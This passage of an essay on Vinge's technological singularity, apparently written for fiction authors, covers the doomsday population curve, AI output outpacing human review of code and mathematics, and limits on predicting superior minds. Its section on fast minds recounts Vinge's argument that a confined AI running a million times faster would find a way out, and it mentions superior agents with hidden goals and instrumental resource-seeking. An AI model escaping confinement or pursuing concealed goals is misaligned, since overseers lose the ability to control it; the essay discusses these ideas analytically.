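The most famous date of this kind was Friday 13 November 2026. It came from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science* that asked how the human population would grow if it carried on as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors argued that a larger human population might grow faster, because people can communicate, form coalitions and work together against nature. For other species, biologists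 usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a bottle.

Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 independent estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the curve N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/τ^0.99 to them, where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until doomsday. This is almost exactly the hyperbolic curve with a = 1. The typical error was about 7 per cent, which is small for data that include guesses about the Roman Empire. On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time remaining. (The paper gives 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.) They noted that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

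The table sets the formula's values against the years in which the United Nations dates each new billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 |
| 2022 (November) | 45 | 8 |

A year before doomsday the formula gave 179 billion people. The real figure when the day came was a little over 8 billion.

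The formula predicted world population well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and real population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* shows real population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The two curves cross at about that time, so small differences between population estimates could explain the disagreement.

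But growth had stopped following the formula long before. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who puts the peak growth rate in the early 1960s, a few years after the paper appeared. The formula required the rate to keep climbing, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993. Anyone who watched only the total could have believed in the curve for thirty years after it stopped being true. For the same reason, a forecaster with a similar curve for AI should watch the growth rate.

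Von Foerster may not have meant the date seriously. It was his 115th birthday, and his own margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls von Foerster's paper tongue-in-cheek and says that its real subject was how a society regulates itself. The paper's last page supports this reading. Von Foerster and his co-authors joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", and then proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control like a thermostat that would hold the population steady. They thought this would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It is now slightly below half because a great many families had fewer children, without any single authority bringing this about.

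If a model reaches infinity on some date, it must fail by then, because no real quantity becomes infinite. This doesn't show which assumption will fail, or that anything dramatic will happen when it does. The population curve failed early and without drama. It also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which von Foerster and his co-authors noted was long before the universe began. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, sees nothing wrong with the mathematics. He thinks von Foerster's mistake was to treat a passing phase of demographic history as a universal law.

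The curve may still matter to the singularity. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes it to a loop in which more people invent more technology, and more technology supports more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed, and industry's machines did not fully make up for the lost growth in the number of researchers. AI might restore the loop, because companies could use money to add artificial researchers without waiting for the population to grow. Some measure of technology could then follow a hyperbolic curve again until something else ran short.

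### A mind that is only faster

The argument from speed is strongest against weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that only runs faster. Vinge used this argument against the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could lock up a superhuman machine and safely use its results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoners' own time, they would surely find a way out.

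At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds and a century takes 53 minutes. When a guard speaks for five seconds, the prisoner has nearly two months to think of an answer, and while the guard sleeps for eight hours, the prisoner has more than 900 years. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years of its own time, several times as long as people have farmed.

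An author who uses such a mind should remember that the rest of the world does not speed up with it. It would wait 2,700 years of its own time for the result of a one-day experiment. It could get very far ahead in mathematics, software or planning, where the work happens in the mind or the machine, but much less far in medicine, where somebody has to wait to see whether the patient recovers.

People could also understand a fast mind of this kind one piece at a time. Each step in its reasoning is one that a person could have taken, so a patient reader with a full record could follow any of its arguments, though never all of them. Vinge thought that a mind better in kind, and not just faster, would be different, since running a dog's mind for a thousand years would probably not produce one human insight.

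Today's companies get something like this speed by running many copies at once. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel for some 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. This amounts to about a hundred years of running time in less than four days. Ten thousand copies working for four days cannot do everything that one mind could do in a century, because they have to divide up the problem and exchange results, but this makes little difference to the people who must check the work afterwards.

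### When output outruns checking

The best-documented case of output outrunning human checking comes from an ordinary software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

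The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of them. Total pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

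The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. People reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89, and commented on 21 per cent, down from 39. Automated review grew from about 19 per cent of changes to 84. This fits the claim that people don't understand changes any faster when output rises, though a count of comments is only a rough measure of understanding.

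He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, but that measure doesn't include faults nobody has noticed yet. They warn that the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, and that nobody assigned the tools at random. They cautiously estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, and that trends across the company account for the rest of the doubling.

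Mathematics is a harsher test, because a proof is either right or wrong and a wrong one can invalidate others that rely on it. OpenAI announced one AI-generated result in May 2026, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more over the summer. On 6 October the company put 722 manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. These numbers partly reflect what OpenAI chose to publish, so they don't measure a growth rate, but the increase is still large.

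Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs 100 to 1,000 dollars. Two weeks of a specialist's work on a single paper would usually cost more.

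Checking began at once but soon slowed. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a wrong sign in one invalidated a construction that two others relied on. The company repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Of the 719 that remained, 300 (about 42 per cent) had their main result in a form that a computer could check. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority that no computer has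 checked.

People may not be able to do much of the remaining work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the AI companies' recent papers "almost impenetrable to human minds". In an article that Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse”?* reprinted, a mathematician at Monash University described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague understood so little of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

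The software company kept its pace by letting unread changes through, whereas mathematicians have mostly declined to count a result as known until somebody has checked it. Accepted mathematical knowledge therefore still grows only as fast as results are checked, and the unchecked papers pile up, much like Vinge's glut of unabsorbed riches. A company, army or government under pressure from a competitor has a strong motive to do what the software company did. If an author wants change to outrun the people in a story, the most believable way to show it may be a meeting where tired managers agree to drop a check.

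### Ways of keeping up

**Abstraction** lets people use a thing without knowing its insides. Most programmers have never read the machine code that their programs turn into, and an engineer can apply a theorem without having studied its proof. Many of the 372 results will fit in a sentence or two even if their proofs run to a hundred pages. Abstraction is the best answer to the idea that people must learn everything new. But an abstraction is safe only after somebody has tested what it hides, and approving a change without reading it skips that test. Mathematicians also lose something when they don't work through a hard problem themselves, because doing so often gives them methods for the next one.

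**Division of labour** spreads the learning over many people, each of whom understands one part and trusts the others. It has worked for centuries, as long as the number of specialists grew with the work. At the software company, the number of specialists did not keep up. In research, checking can depend on a single specialist. According to Toyo Keizai, OpenAI's manuscripts cite Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, more often than any other author, 120 times in 37 of the papers. If the people who know a subject best should check it, he would have years of reading to do on questions he didn't choose.

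With **machine-checked proofs**, a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can test every step. This method can keep up with a fast author. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours to find and 17 to write in Lean and verify.

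A computer can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement matches what people meant. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is more serious. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists as sound mathematics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes the kind of existence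 OpenAI established unless it comes with further properties. If that is right, the announcement would be misleading even if all the Lean code were correct. The problem is harder outside mathematics, where a claim like "this policy will be good for the country" can't be written in Lean.

**AI that explains** could help understanding keep up, because it can produce explanations as fast as results, but readers need to know whether to believe them. Hours after the Yang–Mills code appeared, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. When the Monash mathematician asked ChatGPT about the October papers, it called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. A reader who cannot follow the proof has no way to tell whether the paper or ChatGPT is wrong.

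Trials of AI reviewers suggest how far such help can be trusted. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Points raised by an AI but by no human reviewer were correct 82 per cent of the time. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two people. Adding AI reviewers therefore produces fewer new observations than adding people, and the AIs may well share blind spots. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when AAAI, one of the largest AI conferences, tried AI reviews in its 2026 round, 54 per cent of those surveyed found them useful, but almost half thought the AI had missed something a person would have caught. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects AI to end up both writing and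 reviewing the papers, because one author can already produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing season.

All these replies assume that a person's rate of learning is fixed, but Vinge did not. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small increase in their intelligence, and by 1993 he thought that somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. Direct links to the brain might go much further, and people who had them could keep up with change that left everyone else behind. Vinge admitted that this would create "a rather sinister elite".

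## Working out what can be known about a better mind

If a mind only runs faster than ours, people lack the time to follow all of its thoughts, but with enough patience they could follow any one of them. The argument from quality of mind is that a mind might also be better than ours in kind, so that a person with a full record of its reasoning and a century to study it would still not understand. If that were true of everything such a mind did, an author would have no basis for writing it. Most people who have studied the question think it is true of some things and false of others. The clearest evidence comes from board games, where anyone can check who won.

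### Dogs, rabbits and chimpanzees

Vinge distinguished a strongly superhuman mind from one that is merely fast by imagining a dog's mind running at high speed. A dog with a thousand years to think would still have no language and no numbers. It might learn a lot about smells, but it could never wonder what the stars are made of, because it could not frame the question. If people lack a comparable ability, they would not notice that it is missing either.

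Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence describe minds that are only faster than ours, and that strong superhumanity is a better guide to the world after the singularity. He guessed that strongly superhuman beings would communicate at widely varying rates, some far above speech or writing. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and their self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suspected that our ideas of good and evil would no longer quite fit, because they are based on separate, unchanging minds connected only by limited communication in words.

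His comparison of people with rabbits, robins and chimpanzees makes the same point about power. Such comparisons show that gaps of this size exist in nature, but they don't settle the disputed question of whether another lies above us. The chimpanzee is the most useful example because it is the closest to us. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016), the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet no chimpanzee has taken any part in mathematics or law. A modest physical difference, along with whatever changed in the brain's organisation, was enough to produce this gap, which makes another such step easier to believe in.

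The comparisons with animals are misleading in other ways. People could question a superior machine, record its answers and show them to someone cleverer, which a rabbit cannot do with a farmer. Engineers also choose what the machine trains on and can examine its internals, whereas rabbits had no part in making farmers. And even animals can predict some of what people do. A dog expects a walk when its owner picks up the lead, and a rabbit is right to run from a man with a gun, though it knows nothing about guns. The analogy suggests that people could predict a few of a superior mind's actions that matter to them, but would understand almost none of its reasons.

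### If you could predict every move

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, which covered AI safety among other subjects, states that when a problem is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

The proof is that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it does, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Once Deep Blue played better than the programmers who built it, they could no longer know in advance what it would play.

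The proof rules out only predictions that are exact and reliable. If a player captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can safely take the capturing piece, a beginner can predict that it will. The proof requires only that the predictor be wrong often enough to lose.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that people could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict every move. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years for a move on which it spent three minutes. The entry also limits its claim to people without machine aid. Even someone who carried out every step by hand would get the right move without knowing why it was good.

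In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) extends the proof from chess to decisions in general. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The general proof is sound for someone who can predict every decision, but it doesn't rule out predicting most of them, or all of those in one small area.

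An unpredictable mind is not necessarily a superior one, since toddlers are also hard to predict. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's contributors, who point out that an AI might search a range of options that people handle badly, and so surprise everyone while being less competent overall. This describes some of today's uneven systems fairly well. In fiction, too, strangeness alone doesn't show that a character is brilliant.

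Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will forever make perfectly safe AI impossible, though he thinks people can still make it safer. The proof doesn't quite establish that impossibility. To call a machine safe, people need to know that none of the actions open to it would do serious harm, but they don't need to know which one it will take next. Engineers sometimes prove such things about simple programs without predicting every run. This is difficult for a very capable machine because nobody can list the actions open to it.

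The Principle does not hold in games simple enough for people to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, and many children know how to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against such a child. The child might not guess which square the superintelligence would take first, since all nine allow a draw, but no choice could make the child lose. This exception covers only moves within the game, as a superior player determined to win might bribe the child to lose.

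### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who can't predict a better player's moves can still predict the result, and it isn't obvious how both can be true. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for each legal move. If it has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 per cent. Your numbers will be well calibrated, meaning that moves you rate at 5 per cent turn up about 5 per cent of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to the probabilities you wrote down. At every turn, therefore, you have the same beliefs about Deep Blue's next move as about RandomBlue's. But you expect Deep Blue to beat you,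 and any competent player should beat RandomBlue.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Ten times in a game, your opponent has to choose between two moves that look equally good to you, one of which loses. You give each move a 50 per cent chance of being played. Over many games that is accurate for both opponents, because either move is equally likely to be the good one. But RandomBlue avoids all ten mistakes in only one game out of 1,024, while Deep Blue can calculate which move loses and avoids all ten every time. You are uncertain about RandomBlue's choice because it is random, and about Deep Blue's because you can't work out which move loses. Someone who could work out everything that follows from their beliefs would not have the second kind of uncertainty.

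The two opponents also call for opposite reactions to a surprising move. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought terrible, it has probably drawn a terrible move at random, and you should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays the same move, it has calculated that the move gives better winning chances than any other, including your favourite, so you have most likely missed something and should expect to lose sooner.

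Chess players can use a formula to predict their expected score against an opponent from the two players' ratings. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised the rating system that chess federations use, in which a player's rating rises with good results and falls with bad ones. The expected score per game is E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as half.

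| Rating gap (D) | Weaker player's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

With a gap of 800 points, D/400 is 2, so E is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.0099. In a match of 100 games, the weaker player can expect to score about one point, the equivalent of one win or two draws. The best programs are very roughly 800 points ahead of the best human player, but the comparison is loose because the programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another.

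The formula for chess ratings uses only past results, and people use versions of it for other games. It is a good example of how we can know something about a superior mind without understanding that mind. But it needs a record of results, and nobody will have one for the first mind of its kind.

### What stays predictable

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the same state of mind through a car journey. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you know you'll end up at the airport, and you would be just as confident if your friend's house were on the other side of town. You can predict this because you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city. If you were wrong about the first of these and your friend secretly wanted to keep you in town,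 then the better the driver, the more certainly you would miss the plane.

Knowing a superior mind's goals matters most. This is easy in chess, where the programmers built the goal in, but may be very hard elsewhere. Nick Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, thought that people could learn the goals by asking who will build the first superintelligence and what they value. A superior mind would have the power to make the world fit its values, so the world should settle into one of a fairly small number of states, each matching a plausible set of values. This assumes that the makers give the mind the values they intended. If they fail, many more outcomes are possible.

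Physical law gives firmer predictions, though mostly about what won't happen. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, called it ridiculous to claim that nobody could usefully predict anything about a world with dominant AI, since people can at least exclude some possibilities. However clever a mind is, it shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, because chemists know the rules and why they hold. Faster-than-light travel would also be a surprise, partly because it would make the absence of visitors from elsewhere harder to explain.

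The other common prediction is that a better mind would want resources. Energy, materials and time help with almost any goal, so a mind is likely to want them whatever else it wants. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. LessWrong's entry gives the example of a huge alien machine of unknown purpose. Somebody who recognised superconducting cables in it could conclude that the builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. That is a much bolder claim, because a mind with modest goals, or one that cared only about the next hour, would have little reason to expand.

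People can often predict the large-scale course of a process without being able to follow its details. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of them, the only way to find out what a particular cell will do is to run the whole system. Israeli and Goldenfeld built coarser grids that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of such systems without the small-scale details. History might be partly like this, so an author could reasonably let a character foresee a shortage or a migration without foreseeing any single decision behind it.

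All of these predictions are weaker in the real world than in chess, where both players know which moves are legal and a spectator can see afterwards that a surprising move was one of them. Arbital describes a stronger case, in which an agent wins by means that people hadn't imagined, couldn't have invented, and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. Its evidence is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, though they had the same kind of brain. A general in 950 could have predicted that an invader from 1950 would want the hill, the harbour and the grain, but he would have been badly wrong about how the invader would take them.

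### Move 37

The most famous surprise of this kind came in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games of Go between Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and AlphaGo, a program by the Google-owned company DeepMind. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to hold back its influence. It played the move in a part of the board where no professional would have considered a shoulder hit at that point in the game.

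According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would have played AlphaGo's move 37. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and he lost the game. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, recalls in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃* that people first took the move for a mistake and saw only later that it had decided the game. Not every professional agreed that it had, and one thought that control changed hands several times afterwards. But the commentators clearly reacted at first as if AlphaGo were moving at random, like RandomBlue, and then changed their minds.

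Based on AlphaGo's data, Google put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him his only victory of the match. So a weaker player can sometimes surprise a stronger one, and a writer can let a superior mind be surprised too. But a score of four games to one corresponds to a much smaller gap than the 800 points in the table.

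The match also showed how much depends on knowing the other side's goal and strength. Lee had predicted that he would win by a landslide because he was judging AlphaGo by its games against a weaker professional five months earlier. Several of AlphaGo's good moves looked slack to experts because they were slightly wrong about its goal. They thought it was giving away points, but DeepMind had built it to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20.

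Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo only calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Ten years later he still thought the programs had changed the game's basic concepts. In The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026), he says they made him feel that players had been "frogs in a well", a Korean expression for people who mistake their own small view for the whole world. Unlike Vinge's dog, Lee found out that his view had been limited.

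### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

If a program has learned things about a game that no person knows, researchers can test whether people can learn them too. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many familiar human chess ideas inside the program, so it had some common ground with the people learning from it.

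Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing them, and its network produces a long list of numbers for each position it considers. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and several it rejected, and searched for a simple combination of those numbers that was higher throughout the preferred continuation than in the rejected ones. They treated each combination they found as a candidate concept, without knowing what it meant.

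They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether this student improved on new positions of the same type. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, mostly because of a strict limit on how much the student could know beforehand. To check that the remaining concepts were new, they measured whether each could be reconstructed more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of them.

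Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers gave no verbal explanations and never told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

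| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, to attack a knight, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. Although the bishop ended up on the same square, the pawn's advance had weakened the black king's defences. This allowed White, a few moves later, to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count is nine points for six. The sacrifice leaves White better, but it would lose if the pawn were still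 on its old square.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, but they tested only four players. The later puzzles may have been easier, and the second phase may simply have made the players more willing to try odd moves. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles in between. The paper gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the reported scores imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, though it is still unlikely to be pure chance.

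The study also covered only knowledge that had already been shown to be teachable, so it can't show how much of AlphaZero's chess would have been beyond the grandmasters. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of another program of grandmaster strength represent human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to the program's strength, the accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 per cent, so most of its play seems to rest on something other than these ideas.

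The grandmasters learned to make more of the right moves, but neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the puzzles for a concept had in common. An apprentice to a superior mind might likewise learn to act well on its ideas without being able to put them into words.

### Whether anything is beyond human understanding

Some people deny that strong superhumanity is possible. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Understanding something means having a good explanation of it, and working with explanations is a kind of computation. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil, paper and computers is a general-purpose computer, so a superior mind could differ from us only in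 speed and memory, and we can add to both. Deutsch thinks that believing in things we could never understand amounts to believing in the supernatural.

The Australian novelist Greg Egan has made a similar argument. He compared minds to his home computer from 1988, which could do anything his 2008 one could if he had the patience to swap disks all day. He thought aliens a billion years ahead of us would have plenty to tell us, but that we could follow it with enough time and a very large notebook.

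On this view Vinge's dog is a bad comparison. The dog cannot understand what people do because it falls short of a threshold that people have crossed, and there is no higher threshold, just as no computer is more universal than a universal one. Some evidence supports this. In the last five centuries people have come to understand stars, heredity and the insides of atoms with brains that did not evolve to understand any of them, and nobody has yet named a real thing that has been shown to be beyond human understanding.

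One reply is that the argument leaves out time. Egan himself made an exception for tasks that need a response in real time, which include most of what matters in politics, war or business. A person who takes a thousand years to work out why Deep Blue moved its rook has understood the move, but too late to use that understanding in the game. The mathematicians who couldn't follow OpenAI's October manuscripts may be in a mild version of the same position, since they probably have the ability to understand them but would need years to do it.

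Another reply to Deutsch concerns the word "explain". Computers have calculated the perfect result of every chess position with seven pieces or fewer. In a few of these, one side can force a win that takes more than 500 moves, and strong players can find no plan in most of the sequence. Each move is correct only because exhaustive calculation shows that the others are worse. Deutsch could answer that there is nothing to understand beyond the calculation, which would preserve his claim but narrow it. If a superior mind's best plans turn out to be like those endings, he would still be right that everything explicable is within our reach, but people could check those plans without ever understanding them.

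We also might not be able to tell whether our minds are universal. Any mind will feel universal, because it can't list the questions it is unable to frame. Unlike the dog, Deutsch has an argument from the theory of computation. But that theory covers what a person could compute by following rules, and somebody who follows rules perfectly may understand nothing, like the imaginary clerk who reproduces Deep Blue by hand.

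The grandmasters' results fit both sides. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's new knowledge as ultimately within human grasp, as Deutsch would expect. Yet four of the best players alive still missed more than half of the puzzles after seeing the answers. The universality argument probably defeats the idea that some knowledge is closed to us for ever, but it gives an author no reason to suppose that the characters would understand soon enough.

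### Limits that apply to every mind

Superior minds have limits too, and one of the clearest comes from chaos, the tendency of some systems to turn tiny initial differences into large ones. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with pinball. Each time the ball bounces off one of the round discs on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, enough to turn an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disc. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom, so no mind can predict its path beyond 12 bounces.

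When a ball bounces between discs, the number of bounces an observer can predict is n = ln(L/δ)/ln 5, where L is the size of a disc and δ is the error in the first measurement. Someone who measures the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A mind with perfect knowledge of physics, unlimited computing power and instruments a million times finer could predict only about nine more, and extra intelligence would not extend that.

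Some researchers have argued from this that intelligence has an upper limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks that uncertainty grows so quickly as people look ahead that more computing soon stops helping, and that this limits how intelligently any being can decide. Weather forecasts go wrong for this reason, and human history may be even harder to predict. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

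The paper's reply is that a limit on prediction can exist without our being near it. In a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days away. They also beat professional analysts who had secret information, without having any themselves. Research on experts suggests that people can manage only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop. A mind that could track several thousand causes would have considerable room to improve on our forecasts before reaching the limit set by chaos, at least on questions like elections and prices, where people forecast poorly partly because they leave things out.

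A superior mind also doesn't need to predict everything, because it can wait and correct. A skilled pinball player doesn't work out 12 bounces in advance but watches the ball and hits it when it comes back. The friend on the way to the airport can't foresee an accident on the ring road but will still find another route. Tetlock thinks his forecasters might well have missed the attacks of 11 September 2001 but, once they had happened, could have predicted much of what followed. A believable superior mind would therefore be surprised by some events and recover from them much faster than anyone else. A plan that depends on 30 accidents happening exactly as foreseen isn't believable, because no degree of intelligence makes such prediction possible.

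## Choosing a setting that readers can still follow

A writer who accepts the singularity can no longer simply assume that people like us will rule the galaxy in ten thousand years. Vinge told Blaschke that he found this sad, because he loved stories on the scale of Olaf Stapledon's, which follow humanity for billions of years. He had trouble even imagining an interstellar civilisation that hadn't yet reached its own singularity, and thought that realistic space opera now needed "some almost fantastical assumptions".

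The idea also gives writers plots. Before the singularity, characters have little time to stop it, reach it or survive it. After it, anyone left behind has a mystery to solve. Vinge saw a similar mystery in Fermi's paradox, since astronomers with ever better instruments still find no sign of other civilisations. He thought of the paradox as the counterpart in space of the singularity in time, and a novelist can use either one to explain the other.

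In notes for a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthuman or partly posthuman characters in the background. He thought many hard science fiction authors felt they had to address the singularity, if only to explain why it stayed offstage.

### Stopping just before it

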